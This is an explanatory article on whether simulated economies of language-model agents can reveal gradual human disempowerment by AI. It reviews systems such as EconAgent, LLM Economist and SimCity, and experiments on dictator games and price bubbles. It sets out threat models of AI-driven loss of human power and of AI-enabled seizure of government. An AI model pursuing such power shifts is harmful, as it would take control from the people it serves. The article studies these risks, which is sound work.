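# Can simulated economies of language model agents tell us about AI-driven power shifts?

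## What are these simulations, and what power shifts are they meant to reveal?

A simulated economy is a computer program in which many agents earn, spend, trade or govern under coded rules, and the program records the consequences. Economists have built such programs for decades, but around 2023 researchers began using large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make the agents' decisions. An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it repeatedly receives a description of its situation, chooses an action and sees the result. Researchers can put a hundred of these agents in a simulated market or parliament and observe which ones end up with the most money and influence over decisions.

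This work interests people who worry about AI and power. Power here means the ability to command resources or influence collective outcomes. Some researchers expect humanity to lose it to AI systems gradually, without a coup or another obvious moment to raise the alarm. If they are right, it would be unwise to wait for the historical record to confirm the shift, and a simulation might show it early. Whether the simulation is believable depends largely on what its agents represent.

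### From written rules to language models

These simulations build on the agent-based model, which derives the behaviour of a whole from the separate decisions of its members. The standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Red and blue agents sit on a grid, at most one to a cell. At each step, an agent moves to a random empty cell if the fraction of its neighbours that share its colour is below a threshold. Even when that threshold is modest, the agents can end up in separate red and blue blocks, though nobody wrote segregation into the program. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) explains that such models are attractive because anyone can read the rule, rerun it and study how it produces the pattern.

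Household spending is harder to squeeze into a line of code, though economists do it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *EconAgent*, give a written rule and a language-model version of the same decision: what share of its money should a household spend this month? The written rule, which they adapted from an older model by Matthias Lengnick, is

share spent = (P / (s + z))^β

where P is the price of essential goods, s is the household's savings, z is its income, and β is a number between 0 and 1, which they set to 0.1. Take one of their characters, Adam Mills, a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York City. Mills has $12,456.42 in savings and expects to earn $84,144.58 this month, and essential goods cost $135.82. Leaving tax aside, the rule has him spend about 52% of his savings and income. If the price doubles, the figure goes up to about 56%. Anyone else with the same three numbers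 would spend exactly the same share, every time.

In the language-model version, GPT-3.5, now a very old model, replaces the formula. The program describes Mills's month in English: his age, city and job, last month's spending, the tax he paid, the fall in his expected pay because of a weak labour market, and the interest rate at his bank. It asks the model to consider living costs, future aspirations and the wider economy, and then to give two numbers between 0 and 1, one for his willingness to work and one for the share of his money he would spend on essentials. The program then uses these numbers to update savings and prices, just as it would use the formula's output. The text that tells the model who it is supposed to be is called the persona, and the model that answers is called the backing model.

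So Mills's age, job and worries about the labour market can now affect his spending without anyone deciding in advance how. But nobody can read the rule that determines his spending any more. Blando and colleagues warn that the model may misread its situation, answer differently from one run to the next, react to the wording of the prompt, or botch its calls to the program's functions. They tried the smallest possible substitution, a Schelling grid on which a single agent used a language model to identify which of its neighbours resembled it. The smaller models could fail even at this. The larger ones managed it, and the grid behaved as it had before but ran far more slowly. That is mildly reassuring, but the grid held roughly 320 agents, so one of them was unlikely to affect the overall result much.

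### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, is the fullest statement of the fear that makes these simulations politically interesting. The International Conference on Machine Learning later published a version as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies and states, for all their failures, mostly produce things that people want. They think this happens because people steer these systems both explicitly, by voting, buying, striking and boycotting, and implicitly, since the systems cannot run without them. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse orders. Nobody has ever seen a modern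 state or economy without this dependence, so it is easy to overlook how much it matters.

In the United States, according to the paper, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. So people do most of the buying and much of the producing, and their wages pay for a good part of what they buy.

Now suppose AI systems can do nearly all of that work more cheaply. Firms that let AI make decisions would outcompete firms that insist on human oversight. Wages would fall, and without redistribution on a scale never yet tried, human consumers would have less influence on the economy. Strikes would put less pressure on employers, who could use AI instead. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens, much as the governments of some oil-rich states do now. People would also have less influence over culture as AI systems produced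 and spread more of what people read and watch.

Fixing one problem can make another worse. If the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, for example, it gains economic leverage over them just as it stops depending on their taxes. Companies, governments and individuals can cause all of this by following their own incentives, even if no AI system wants power. People end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which is what the paper means by disempowered.

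The paper also describes the labour share as remarkably stable for over a century, but recent American data fit poorly with that description. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that labour's share in the nonfarm business sector fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026. These levels are not directly comparable with the paper's 60%, because they cover a narrower part of the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a further drop in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, and its index in *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell slightly again in the third quarter.

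Most of the decline in workers' share of income came before people had chatbots, so it isn't clear evidence that AI is already disempowering workers. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, cites the economist Gregory Daco's view that even the recent surprising gains in productivity predate AI. The most obvious real-world measure therefore moves for reasons unrelated to AI. In a simulation, the experimenter can add AI workers and leave everything else unchanged, which is a large part of its appeal.

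### Poorer, or just less important?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. For example, if household incomes double while the economy grows tenfold, households are richer but their share of the economy falls by four-fifths. Politically, a country might still hold elections and have less crime and better public services, while voters, and eventually politicians, have little influence over decisions.

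In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich on paper, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Politically, it means that people can neither understand nor restrain the state. The distinction between absolute and relative disempowerment matters when designing a simulation, because one that tracks only living standards would count relative disempowerment as a success.

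Both degrees differ from the concentration of power in a few people's hands, which is a separate worry with its own literature. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a small group might use an AI workforce to seize a government, or grow so rich that it could ignore one, while most people lost the ability to understand what was happening and coordinate against it. That small group would gain power, whereas in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, even billionaires can lose it.

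*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, doubts that humans as a whole would lose power without a few of them gaining it. It argues that AI systems own nothing by default, so if wages disappear, all income goes to the humans who own capital, even if there are few of them. If AI systems start earning money, governments can tax it. The notes consider scenarios where everyone loses power, even though AI reliably does what its developers intend, about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what its developers intend. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this with a point from an essay by Millidge, that owning capital doesn't guarantee keeping power when growth is fast. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost out to entrepreneurs. Since the entrepreneurs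 were also human, however, the example rather supports the objection. A simulation meant to inform this dispute has to record which humans hold wealth as well as how much humans hold in total.

Other critics think the slide would never get that far. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says there is no reason for AI systems around the world to collude against people, and predicts that checks and balances will hold. This reply partly misses the argument it criticizes, which doesn't require collusion.

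Jedlička (2026) makes a stronger objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* All the feedback in the argument runs in one direction, Jedlička objects, so society drifts towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, even though people have often organised, resisted and changed course in the history of technology. Kulveit and colleagues consider that people might notice and coordinate, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to sway politics and public opinion the other way. They may be right, but written argument alone won't settle whether public resistance or corporate influence would be stronger.

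### Agents that play people and agents that play AI

Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's authors, suggested the experiment. In an entry called "Simulating entire civilizations" in the May 2025 list *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, Douglas notes that researchers can now run hundreds of interacting agents. Douglas wanted to see how ideas spread through groups of AI systems, which ideas survive, and how good such groups are at escaping arrangements that are stable but bad for everyone. Douglas thought such work might eventually give an empirical understanding of how civilizations behave, and that this understanding is close to a precondition for things going well once AI matches people in every area.

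According to the same list, many existing models assume that property rights will hold, though whether they will is part of what is in dispute. A simulated economy has the same problem if its code makes theft impossible.

The idea had circulated on AI safety forums before Douglas wrote it up. One earlier post argued for experiments that approximate deploying many AI systems across a whole society, on the grounds that safety research mostly examines one system at a time and some dangers appear only when many interact. It compared the method to war games, which armies have used for more than a century. It also acknowledged the biggest worry, that short, simple laboratory runs may reveal little about long, complicated real events.

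Douglas said these simulations are interesting because they offer a view of how people interact, and because AI systems interacting with each other will matter in their own right. Using the simulations to study people and using them to study AI systems are different experiments, and it is easy to run one while thinking about the other.

Adam Mills is a human surrogate, an LLM agent that plays a person. He is useful to the extent that he spends as a real athlete with that bank balance would, including any bad habits. A cleverer backing model that budgets better than any human would make Mills a worse surrogate. The way to check him is to compare him with data on people.

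An AI participant is an LLM agent that plays an AI system. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way, takes a payment in a virtual currency, and spends it later on something its user cares about more. In a simulation, this assistant has to haggle like the assistants that companies will deploy, not like a person, so it needs similar models, tools and instructions to theirs.

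That standard is easier to meet in one respect, because a researcher can put the real product into the simulation but can't do the same with a household. It is also harder, because the products of three years from now do not exist yet. Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish markets that someone deliberately builds and seals off for safe experiments from unplanned markets that trade freely with the human economy. They expect the unplanned kind by default, so an experiment with AI participants in a sealed market has to leave out the trade with the human economy that they expect.

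The two roles are easy to confuse because one backing model can play both in the same run, as the barista and as the system that replaces the barista. Evidence that it plays one role well is not evidence about how well it plays the other.

A simulation of a power shift from people to AI systems needs agents that play each role. If every agent plays an AI system, the simulation has no people who could lose power, vote, protest or stop buying, so Jedlička's missing opposition results from the simulation's design. A simulation in which every agent plays a person has no AI system for them to lose power to.

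Some agents will also have to play people who rely on AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot users give up their own judgement, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone. To simulate a worker in such a team, a researcher has to reproduce the advice a real assistant would give and make the worker follow it about as often as real workers do.

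## How is a simulated economy built?

A simulated economy runs on the same basic loop whether its agents play people or AI systems. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) breaks this loop into steps. The program stores the state of the whole economy, including every price, tax rate and bank balance. Each agent receives the part of that state it is supposed to know and chooses an action. The program combines everyone's actions to calculate the new state, and the next month begins.

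In most of these systems, a language model makes the individual decisions and ordinary code calculates their combined effect. Mi and colleagues train their simulated households on survey data instead of prompting a language model, but they also use code for the second step. They say this step would be hard to learn from data because few datasets follow households, firms and markets through the same event. So economists still write the market rules by hand, and much of the outcome depends on those rules.

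### One month in EconAgent

EconAgent, the system that contains Adam Mills, is old by now, but researchers still reuse its prompts and compare newer systems with it. Li and colleagues gave it 100 households and ran it for 240 simulated months. One run took about two hours and cost about $30.

Each month starts with the prompt, which includes a persona with a name, an age between 18 and 60 that follows the American age distribution, and a job that fits the agent's wage. Li and colleagues drew the wages from a Pareto distribution, in which a few people earn far more than everyone else, and had the language model suggest ten job titles for each tenth of the wage distribution. The jobs range from baristas and cashiers near the bottom to anaesthesiologists near the top.

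The prompt also includes a memory, mainly the previous month's exchange. At the end of each quarter, the program has the model write its conclusions from recent changes in jobs, prices and interest rates, and saves them for later prompts. This reflection step seems to matter, because when Li and colleagues removed it, inflation came close to 15% in the first three years.

The agent then returns its two numbers, for work and consumption. The number for work is the probability that the agent works that month. An agent that answers 0.90 has a 90% chance of working exactly 168 hours and a 10% chance of earning nothing, so agents can't choose to work part-time.

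Code does everything else. Every working household adds 168 units to a common stock of goods, G. The code taxes wages at the 2018 US federal rates, splits the revenue equally among all households, and adds up how many units they want to buy, D. It then measures the imbalance between demand and stock:

φ = (D − G) / max(D, G)

If people want more than there is, φ is positive, and wages and prices go up. If there is a glut, they go down. With w for a household's hourly wage and P for the price of goods, the updates are

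w ← w × (1 + a random number between 0 and 0.05φ)

P ← P × (1 + a random number between 0 and 0.10φ)

This example follows one household through a month, using invented numbers. Rosa, a barista, has $2,000 in savings and earns $20 an hour, and goods cost $18 a unit. The model outputs 0.90 for work, which gives her a 90% chance of working that month, and 0.30 for consumption, the share of her money she wants to spend. A random draw determines that she works, so she earns $3,360 for 168 hours. She owes $394 under the tax brackets in Mills's prompt, and suppose her equal share of everyone's taxes is $434. She now has $2,000 + $3,360 − $394 + $434 = $5,400. She wants to spend 30% of that, or $1,620, which would buy 90 units.

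Suppose the 100 households together want 20,000 units and the stock is 16,000. Then φ = 4,000 / 20,000 = 0.2, so the price can rise by up to 2% and Rosa's wage by up to 1%. If the random draws are 1.5% and 0.5%, the price rises to $18.27 and her wage to $20.10.

Households shop in random order until the goods run out. Rosa ends the month with 90 units and $3,780 if she shops early at the old price, or with no goods and her full $5,400 if she shops last. Either way, her next prompt includes the new price and the new wage, and the model generates another response.

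Once a year the code also resets the interest rate using a Taylor rule, a standard formula for how central banks respond to inflation and unemployment:

r = max(0.01 + 0.02 + 0.5 × (inflation − 0.02) + 0.5 × (0.04 − unemployment), 0)

With inflation at 2% and unemployment at 4%, this gives 3%, the rate in Mills's prompt. With inflation at 3% and unemployment at 6%, it gives 2.5%.

The constants in the wage and price rules have effects that no agent chose or can bargain to change. Prices can't rise by more than 10% in a month, however severe the shortage. Wages move half as fast as prices on average, so workers lose purchasing power during a long shortage and gain it during a long glut.

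Agents in EconAgent also have nobody to bargain with, because Li and colleagues left firms for future work. Wages aren't deducted from any employer's account, and the money Rosa spends doesn't go to any owner. Because EconAgent has no owners, it can't help with the dispute over whether AI would leave a few owners of capital in control.

The designers of a simulated economy also choose the order of events. In EconAgent, all households decide before prices change. In *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), which like EconAgent uses language models for households and written rules for the firm and the government, the code updates the economy after each household's turn, so the last household faces different conditions from the first. The choice of language model matters too. *Shachi* (2025) describes a rerun of EconAgent in which different models produced different economies.

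### A planner that sets taxes, and voters who can remove it

Tax rates are fixed in EconAgent, but in *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) a planner agent chooses them. The main experiments have one planner and 100 workers, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, makes all their decisions.

The program draws each worker's hourly earning power from a curve fitted to incomes in the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. A language model wrote the personas using population statistics. One is a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. Another is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works over 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as punishment for success. The personas match the census on each characteristic separately, so combinations such as age and occupation are only approximately right.

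Each worker chooses between 0 and 100 hours of work a week. The code multiplies hours by earning power, takes the tax, shares it out equally, and gives the worker a score, called utility:

u = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − ψ l^δ

Here c is income after tax and l is hours worked. The first part rises with income, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The second part subtracts the burden of work. The constants η, ψ and δ set the strength of each effect. In one version of the experiment, the language model also judges whether the persona would be satisfied with the tax system, and the code deducts a penalty if it would not be.

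The prompt then includes advice on raising the worker's utility. For example, it may say that working less lowered utility, so the worker should work more. Real people don't get a monthly utility score with instructions for improving it. Although the simulated workers have biographies, they are partly stand-ins for people and partly a procedure for finding choices with higher utility. That is fine for studying tax design, but it makes them weaker evidence about how people behave.

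The planner proposes a marginal tax rate, the rate on the next dollar earned, for each of the seven US federal brackets. It can change each rate by up to 20 percentage points per tax year, which lasts 128 rounds to give workers time to adjust. It sees the distribution of incomes and utilities and its own best past tax schedules. Its goal is to maximise the sum of every worker's utility divided by that worker's income, so low earners count for more. The researchers made the most political decision in the simulation by choosing this goal, which the planner can't change.

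Karten and colleagues compare the planner with a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best marginal rate at a given income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value society places on an extra dollar for people above that income, relative to an extra dollar for the average person. The number a reflects how many people earn about that much compared with how many earn more, and e is how strongly people cut their earnings when they keep less of each dollar. With invented values of G = 0.2, a = 2 and e = 0.25, the formula gives a rate of 62%. If e doubles, the rate drops to 44%. But e can itself change when tax rates do. A planner that keeps trying tax schedules and observing the response doesn't need to know e in advance.

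With seven brackets and the satisfaction penalty, the planner's schedule scored 93% higher on social welfare than the actual US rates, and the schedule labelled Saez scored 114% higher than those rates. Karten and colleagues couldn't estimate a single value of e for this comparison, so they searched for better schedules near the planner's solution. The Saez schedule also scored higher than the planner's in a simpler test with three brackets, so the results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that the planner improves on Saez.

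The model came fairly close to a tuned economic benchmark, which is still a decent result for a small model that works only from text. The 93% means little outside the simulation, because utility has no natural zero. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility would change the percentage without changing anyone's behaviour.

In some runs, the workers read the candidates' platforms at the end of each tax year and vote on whether to keep the planner or elect a challenger. For questions of power, this is the most interesting addition. One sample candidate proposes lowering tax rates in the middle brackets and raising them slightly at the very top, reasoning that this "keeps my reinvestment margin high while sounding fair to the median voter".

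In a society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. Nobody programmed this alliance, though it isn't very surprising, since any two of three voters are a majority. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when a good schedule came in and drifted after a bad one.

Few simulations let agents change the rules. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds that most of the work uses simpler environments. Even in LLM Economist, where workers can replace the planner by election, they can't abolish the election.

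### Employers, owners and a government

*SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes much of what EconAgent leaves out. Its simulated city has up to 1,000 households, 44 kinds of goods, and firms that hire, fire, borrow and set their own prices and wages. GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, makes most of the decisions.

A month in SimCity has four stages:

1. Firms produce goods, then households and firms buy what they had planned to buy.
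2. Firms pay dividends, and the government collects taxes and pays benefits.
3. New firms open, bankrupt ones close, and new residents may arrive.
4. The agents review their situation and decide what to do next.

Only the fourth stage uses language models. The agents act by calling functions from a list. A household can call functions to resign, take a particular job, borrow, invest, move home or change the share of its income it spends on food. The program checks each call before carrying it out.

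In SimCity, production follows a formula common in economics, Y = A × L^(1−α) × K^α, where L is labour adjusted for skill, K is capital such as machinery, and A is overall productivity. A firm's agent can hire more people or buy more capital, but it can't invent a different way to produce. Households can put money into a shared investment pool. When the pool is large enough, a model that can read images uses a map of the city to choose a type of firm and a location. The investors receive shares, so the simulation can record who owns the economy as well as who works in it.

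The government's agent can change tax brackets, adjust a basic income and invest public money. In the paper's sample decision, the government had 878.74 in its account after a collapse in food production. The model wrote a paragraph of reasons, then raised the basic income, cut taxes and ordered an investment of 500,000 without calling the function for borrowing. It deliberated, but the decision isn't very reassuring about how well it governs.

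A Taylor rule sets the central bank's target interest rate, and another formula moves the actual rate a fifth of the way toward that target, although Feng and colleagues list the bank among the language-model agents.

The prompts are also worth reading closely. One describes a household member named David, aged 54, as a "Disorganized, Unadventurous woman", so nobody seems to have checked that the parts of the persona fit together. More importantly, David's prompt includes an instruction to spend a larger share of income on luxuries and a smaller share on food if income rises. This pattern is called Engel's law, and Feng and colleagues count it among the regularities that their city reproduces. Given the instruction, that result is unsurprising. Checking whether the rest of a simulated economy resembles a real one takes more careful tests, but reading the prompt is an easy first step.

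### Asking about types of people

A thousand households is still a very small city. EconAgent's 24,000 monthly decisions cost $30, or about an eighth of a cent each. At that rate, simulating New York City's 8.4 million people would cost about $10,500 for one month and $2.5 million for twenty years. Models have become cheaper since 2023, but researchers need to pay for many repeat runs.

Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, avoid most of this cost by asking the model about types of people, which they call archetypes. They simulated all 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. They give the model a person's gender, age, area and income, the recent change in infections, how long the pandemic has lasted and any stimulus payment. They then ask it to answer yes or no to whether this person would isolate at home and whether they would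 go to work.

The program prompts the model several times about each type of person and turns the answers into a probability. Suppose the model returns "yes, yes, no" when prompted about whether women in their thirties on middle incomes in Brooklyn would work. The program then makes a separate random draw for each woman of that type, with a two-thirds chance of working, so they don't all make the same choice. The code uses these choices to calculate infections and unemployment, and includes the simulated infections in the next prompt.

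The number of queries depends on the number of types, questions and repetitions, not on the size of the population. Chopra and colleagues needed only 400 queries to get one weekly decision for everyone in the city.

They also tested whether sorting people into types improved forecasts. With a budget of 300 queries per step, they compared a simulation of 8.4 million people sorted into types with one of 300 people who each had their own query, scaling up the results for the 300. A third version had 8.4 million people who followed hand-written rules. They fitted each version to past data, then measured the mean squared error of its forecasts, which penalises large misses heavily.

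| Version | Error for unemployment | Error for infections |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million people, by type | 25 | 95 |
| 8.4 million people, hand-written rules | 41 | 2,915 |
| 300 people, one query each | 57 | 4,312 |

So a full-scale simulation using old-fashioned rules did better than one that simulated a small group of people individually. That makes sense for an epidemic, which spreads through millions of contacts, but it may not hold for a parliament, where 300 people may be the whole population. The types were also far from perfect. In a separate check, their working patterns moved in line with the real data in only three of New York's five boroughs.

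Two simulated people of the same type differ only by their random draws, so nobody can be consistently shrewder, greedier or more stubborn than the rest of their type. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that archetypes may miss differences between individuals. Missing them may not matter much for forecasting unemployment, but a simulation of who ends up in control probably needs a few unusual people.

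Researchers can also save money by calling the language model less often. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that OASIS, a simulated social network for up to a million agents, doesn't call the model for every action or keep every agent active all the time. Another option is to train a small, fast model to imitate the large one. *APS* (2026) describes a small model that learned from 8 million answers in a simulation of one million agents and then ran ten million agents. But changing the large model, the prompt or the population generally means collecting new answers and training the small model again.

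### What the model decides and what the code fixes

A simulation can only show shifts in power that result from actions its code permits. None of the four systems below lets an agent organise a strike, refuse to pay tax or seize someone else's property, so the absence of these actions from a run is no evidence that they wouldn't happen if the code allowed them.

| System | Simulated population | The language model decides | The code fixes |
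|---|---|---|---|
| EconAgent, by Li and colleagues | 100 households | Probability of working; share of money to spend | Working hours, production, wage and price updates, tax rates, equal rebates, interest rate |
| LLM Economist, by Karten and colleagues | 100 workers and a planner | Hours worked, satisfaction with taxes, tax rates, platforms and votes | Earning power, utility formula, the planner's goal, limits on tax changes, equal rebates, election dates |
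| SimCity, by Feng and colleagues | Up to 1,000 households, plus firms, a government and a central bank | Jobs, spending, borrowing and investment; firms' prices, wages and hiring; new firms; taxes and basic income | Available actions, production formula, order of the month, dividend payments, bankruptcy, interest-rate rule |
| New York model, by Chopra and colleagues | 8.4 million people | Whether each type of person would work or isolate | Each person's random draw, contact networks, spread of infection, the link between willingness to work and unemployment |

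## Do the agents decide as people do in economic experiments?

For decades, economists have run experiments in which paid volunteers split money with strangers or trade imaginary shares. To test whether language model agents can stand in for people, a researcher can give them the same instructions and compare their choices with the volunteers'. Individual fidelity is how closely single agents' decisions match those of real people in the same situation. Aggregate fidelity is how closely the overall results match, such as the average price in a market. Agents can match overall results fairly well while deciding quite differently from people, which makes a simulation look more trustworthy than it is.

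### Splitting money with a stranger

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) made an early and influential case for testing models this way. They call the simulated subject *Homo silicus*, a play on *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. Their first draft used GPT-3, and the February 2026 version repeats the work with newer models.

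One of their experiments uses dictator games, which the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had run with people. The "dictator" chooses between two ways of dividing money with another player, who has no say. In one of the six games, the first option gives each player 400, and the second gives them more in total but divides it unequally. In that game, 52% of people chose the equal division.

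GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek each played every game 100 times without a persona. Their choices were quite unlike people's. Llama tended to make selfish choices, while the other three tended to pick whichever option had the larger total payoff. The models' training data almost certainly included Charness and Rabin's paper, so training on a report of an experiment evidently doesn't make a model behave like the people who took part.

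Horton and colleagues then gave the agents one-sentence personas, such as "You only care about fairness between players". Others were told to care only about the total payoff, or only about their own. The models followed these instructions almost perfectly, though two deviated from them in a game where the fair choice was also the spiteful one.

A group of people might resemble a mixture of the three types, even though hardly anyone is as single-minded as one of them. The researchers therefore searched for the mixture whose combined choices came closest to the volunteers' choices. For GPT-4o, this was 53% selfish agents, 37% agents that maximised the total payoff and 10% agents that favoured fairness. The researchers then tested the mixtures on new two-stage games, in which one player either accepts a fixed division or lets the other player choose. Across the four models, the mean squared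 error in predicting the share of people choosing each option fell from 0.182 without personas to 0.094 with the mixtures.

Halving the squared error on games with a different structure is a real improvement. But after taking square roots, the typical miss only fell from about 43 percentage points to about 31, which is still large. The individual agents in the mixture aren't realistic either. Real people might be generous when giving costs them little money and selfish when it costs them a lot, whereas each of these agents always acts on the same motive.

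### Will they inflate a bubble?

A dictator game ends after one or two choices, but in a market each decision changes the conditions for the next one. Economists also have a standard experiment for linked decisions like these, and people reliably do badly in it.

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, a paper that later took the blunter title *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, gave each trader 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% interest per period. A share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability, so it pays 0.7 on average. After 30 periods, the experimenter buys back every share for 14. The value of a share is therefore

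0.7 / 0.05 = 14

from beginning to end, because at that price it earns the same 5% as cash. Someone who pays 28 earns only 2.5% and loses 14 at the end, unless they find a buyer first.

A bubble starts when traders see the price of a share rising and buy it, even if they realise it is overpriced, because they expect to sell it to somebody else at a higher price. If enough traders do this, the price does rise, which encourages them to do it again. Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with human traders, and the average price across those markets typically differed from the share's true value of 14 by about 21.

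They then filled each market with 20 copies of one language model. With GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the price typically stayed within 1 of the true value. GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 behaved more like people, but their prices were typically off by only 4 or 5, and GPT-3.5's price kept climbing without a crash. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the price sank well below 14 and then recovered, the reverse of a bubble. Wealth also ended up more equal among the agents than among people, which is a serious defect if the simulation is meant to show who gets rich.

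Whether language model agents produce a price bubble depends on which model is used. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used nearly the same market with fourteen models and found that the average price rose above 14 and then fell back, but the models differed enormously. DeepSeek V3 priced the share almost exactly right, while Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o Mini typically missed by more than 10. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest error of all, yet its newer version, Llama 3.3 70B, missed by only about 0.2. A researcher could therefore make a bubble disappear just by routinely upgrading the model behind the agents.

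The agents expected recent price rises to continue, a common human error. However, they traded on their forecasts much more consistently than human investors, who often say they expect higher prices but leave their money where it is. Ouyang and Sui suggest this is because a model has just written its forecast, which is part of the text from which it produces its trade.

They also report that the agents, like human investors, tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep shares that had lost it, but I think the evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

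A trader who has bought no extra shares counts as having a gain exactly when the price is above 14, which is when a sensible trader would sell anyway.

The prompt also affected the size of the bubbles, which were larger when the agents were told to chase trends and smaller when they were told to focus on the share's true value.

### When forecasts feed on themselves

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, used a simpler market in which nobody trades. Six agents forecast a price for 50 periods and earn more when they are accurate, and their average forecast largely determines the price. In one version, which resembles a stock market,

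price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3)

and in the other, which resembles a market for crops,

price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast)

plus a little random noise in both. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60 in either market. But suppose everyone forecasts 80. The stock-like price is then about 79, so the forecasters look clever and have little reason to change their minds. The crop-like price is about 41, because farmers who expect a high price grow too much, and the forecasters learn quickly that they were wrong.

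Like people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed trends in the stock-like market and ignored them in the crop-like one. GPT-4 followed trends about as strongly as people did. In the crop-like market, prices settled near 60 within about ten periods for human groups, 10 to 15 for GPT-4, and about 25 for GPT-3.5. This is one of the better matches between models and people, but it depended on the set-up. When GPT-4's prompt included only one of its previous answers instead of three, its market didn't settle.

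The models' forecasting strategies were also less varied than people's. One GPT-3.5 bubble ended when an agent gave a lower forecast, even though it had just written that it expected the price to keep rising. The lower forecast therefore seems to have come from random variation in the model's output rather than a changed expectation.

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) followed this up by testing 15 mostly newer models in a stock-like market. The true value is again 60, and the experimenters cap forecasts at 1,000 but don't mention the cap until someone tries to exceed it. In earlier experiments with people in this market, five of six groups produced a bubble, and the groups' highest prices averaged nearly 800.

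| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

Two more models, o3-mini and OLMO-Think, produced a bubble every time. The remaining seven produced none, but most of their agents made systematically biased forecasts. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, behaved most like people overall, though its bubbles grew too fast and deflated too slowly.

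Saxena and colleagues think that bubbles need models of middling ability, because weak models don't extrapolate a trend aggressively enough and strong ones work out from the dividend and the interest rate that the asset is worth 60. Their experiment with Qwen3-14B fits this account, since the bubbles disappeared when they switched off the model's reasoning.

Newer models may or may not speculate, and the other models in the market affect whether they do. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at or near 60 among copies of themselves. When each was placed with five Qwen3-14B agents, it started at 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. Gemini tried to predict the others' predictions and earned 536 per period, compared with their 388. It also made the bubbles sharper, while GPT-5 Mini made them gentler. In another market, with six different models, bubbles formed in about half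 of 50 runs, even though only two of the six models produced bubbles on their own.

If the agents represent AI trading products, their departures from human behaviour are findings rather than errors. If they are meant to stand in for people, another problem is that some models recognised the experiment. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, sometimes used the price formula without being given it. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of recognising the experiment, so its resemblance to people is more believable than o3's.

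### The same average from different people

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared models and people on both levels, using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, a player whose partner cooperates earns more by defecting than by cooperating. Two neighbours who cooperate earn 7 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator earns nothing. If both defect, neither earns anything.

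The agents played on the same networks as the human volunteers in an earlier experiment. One was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours. The prompts called the two choices "green" and "brown" so that a model would be less likely to recognise the game.

Nine open-weight models cooperated at very different levels. The researchers picked the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4, for the rest of the study. As with people, its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference. On the grid, people cooperated 37% of the time on average and the agents 29%. These rates are close, but not impressively so, given that this model was the closest match of nine.

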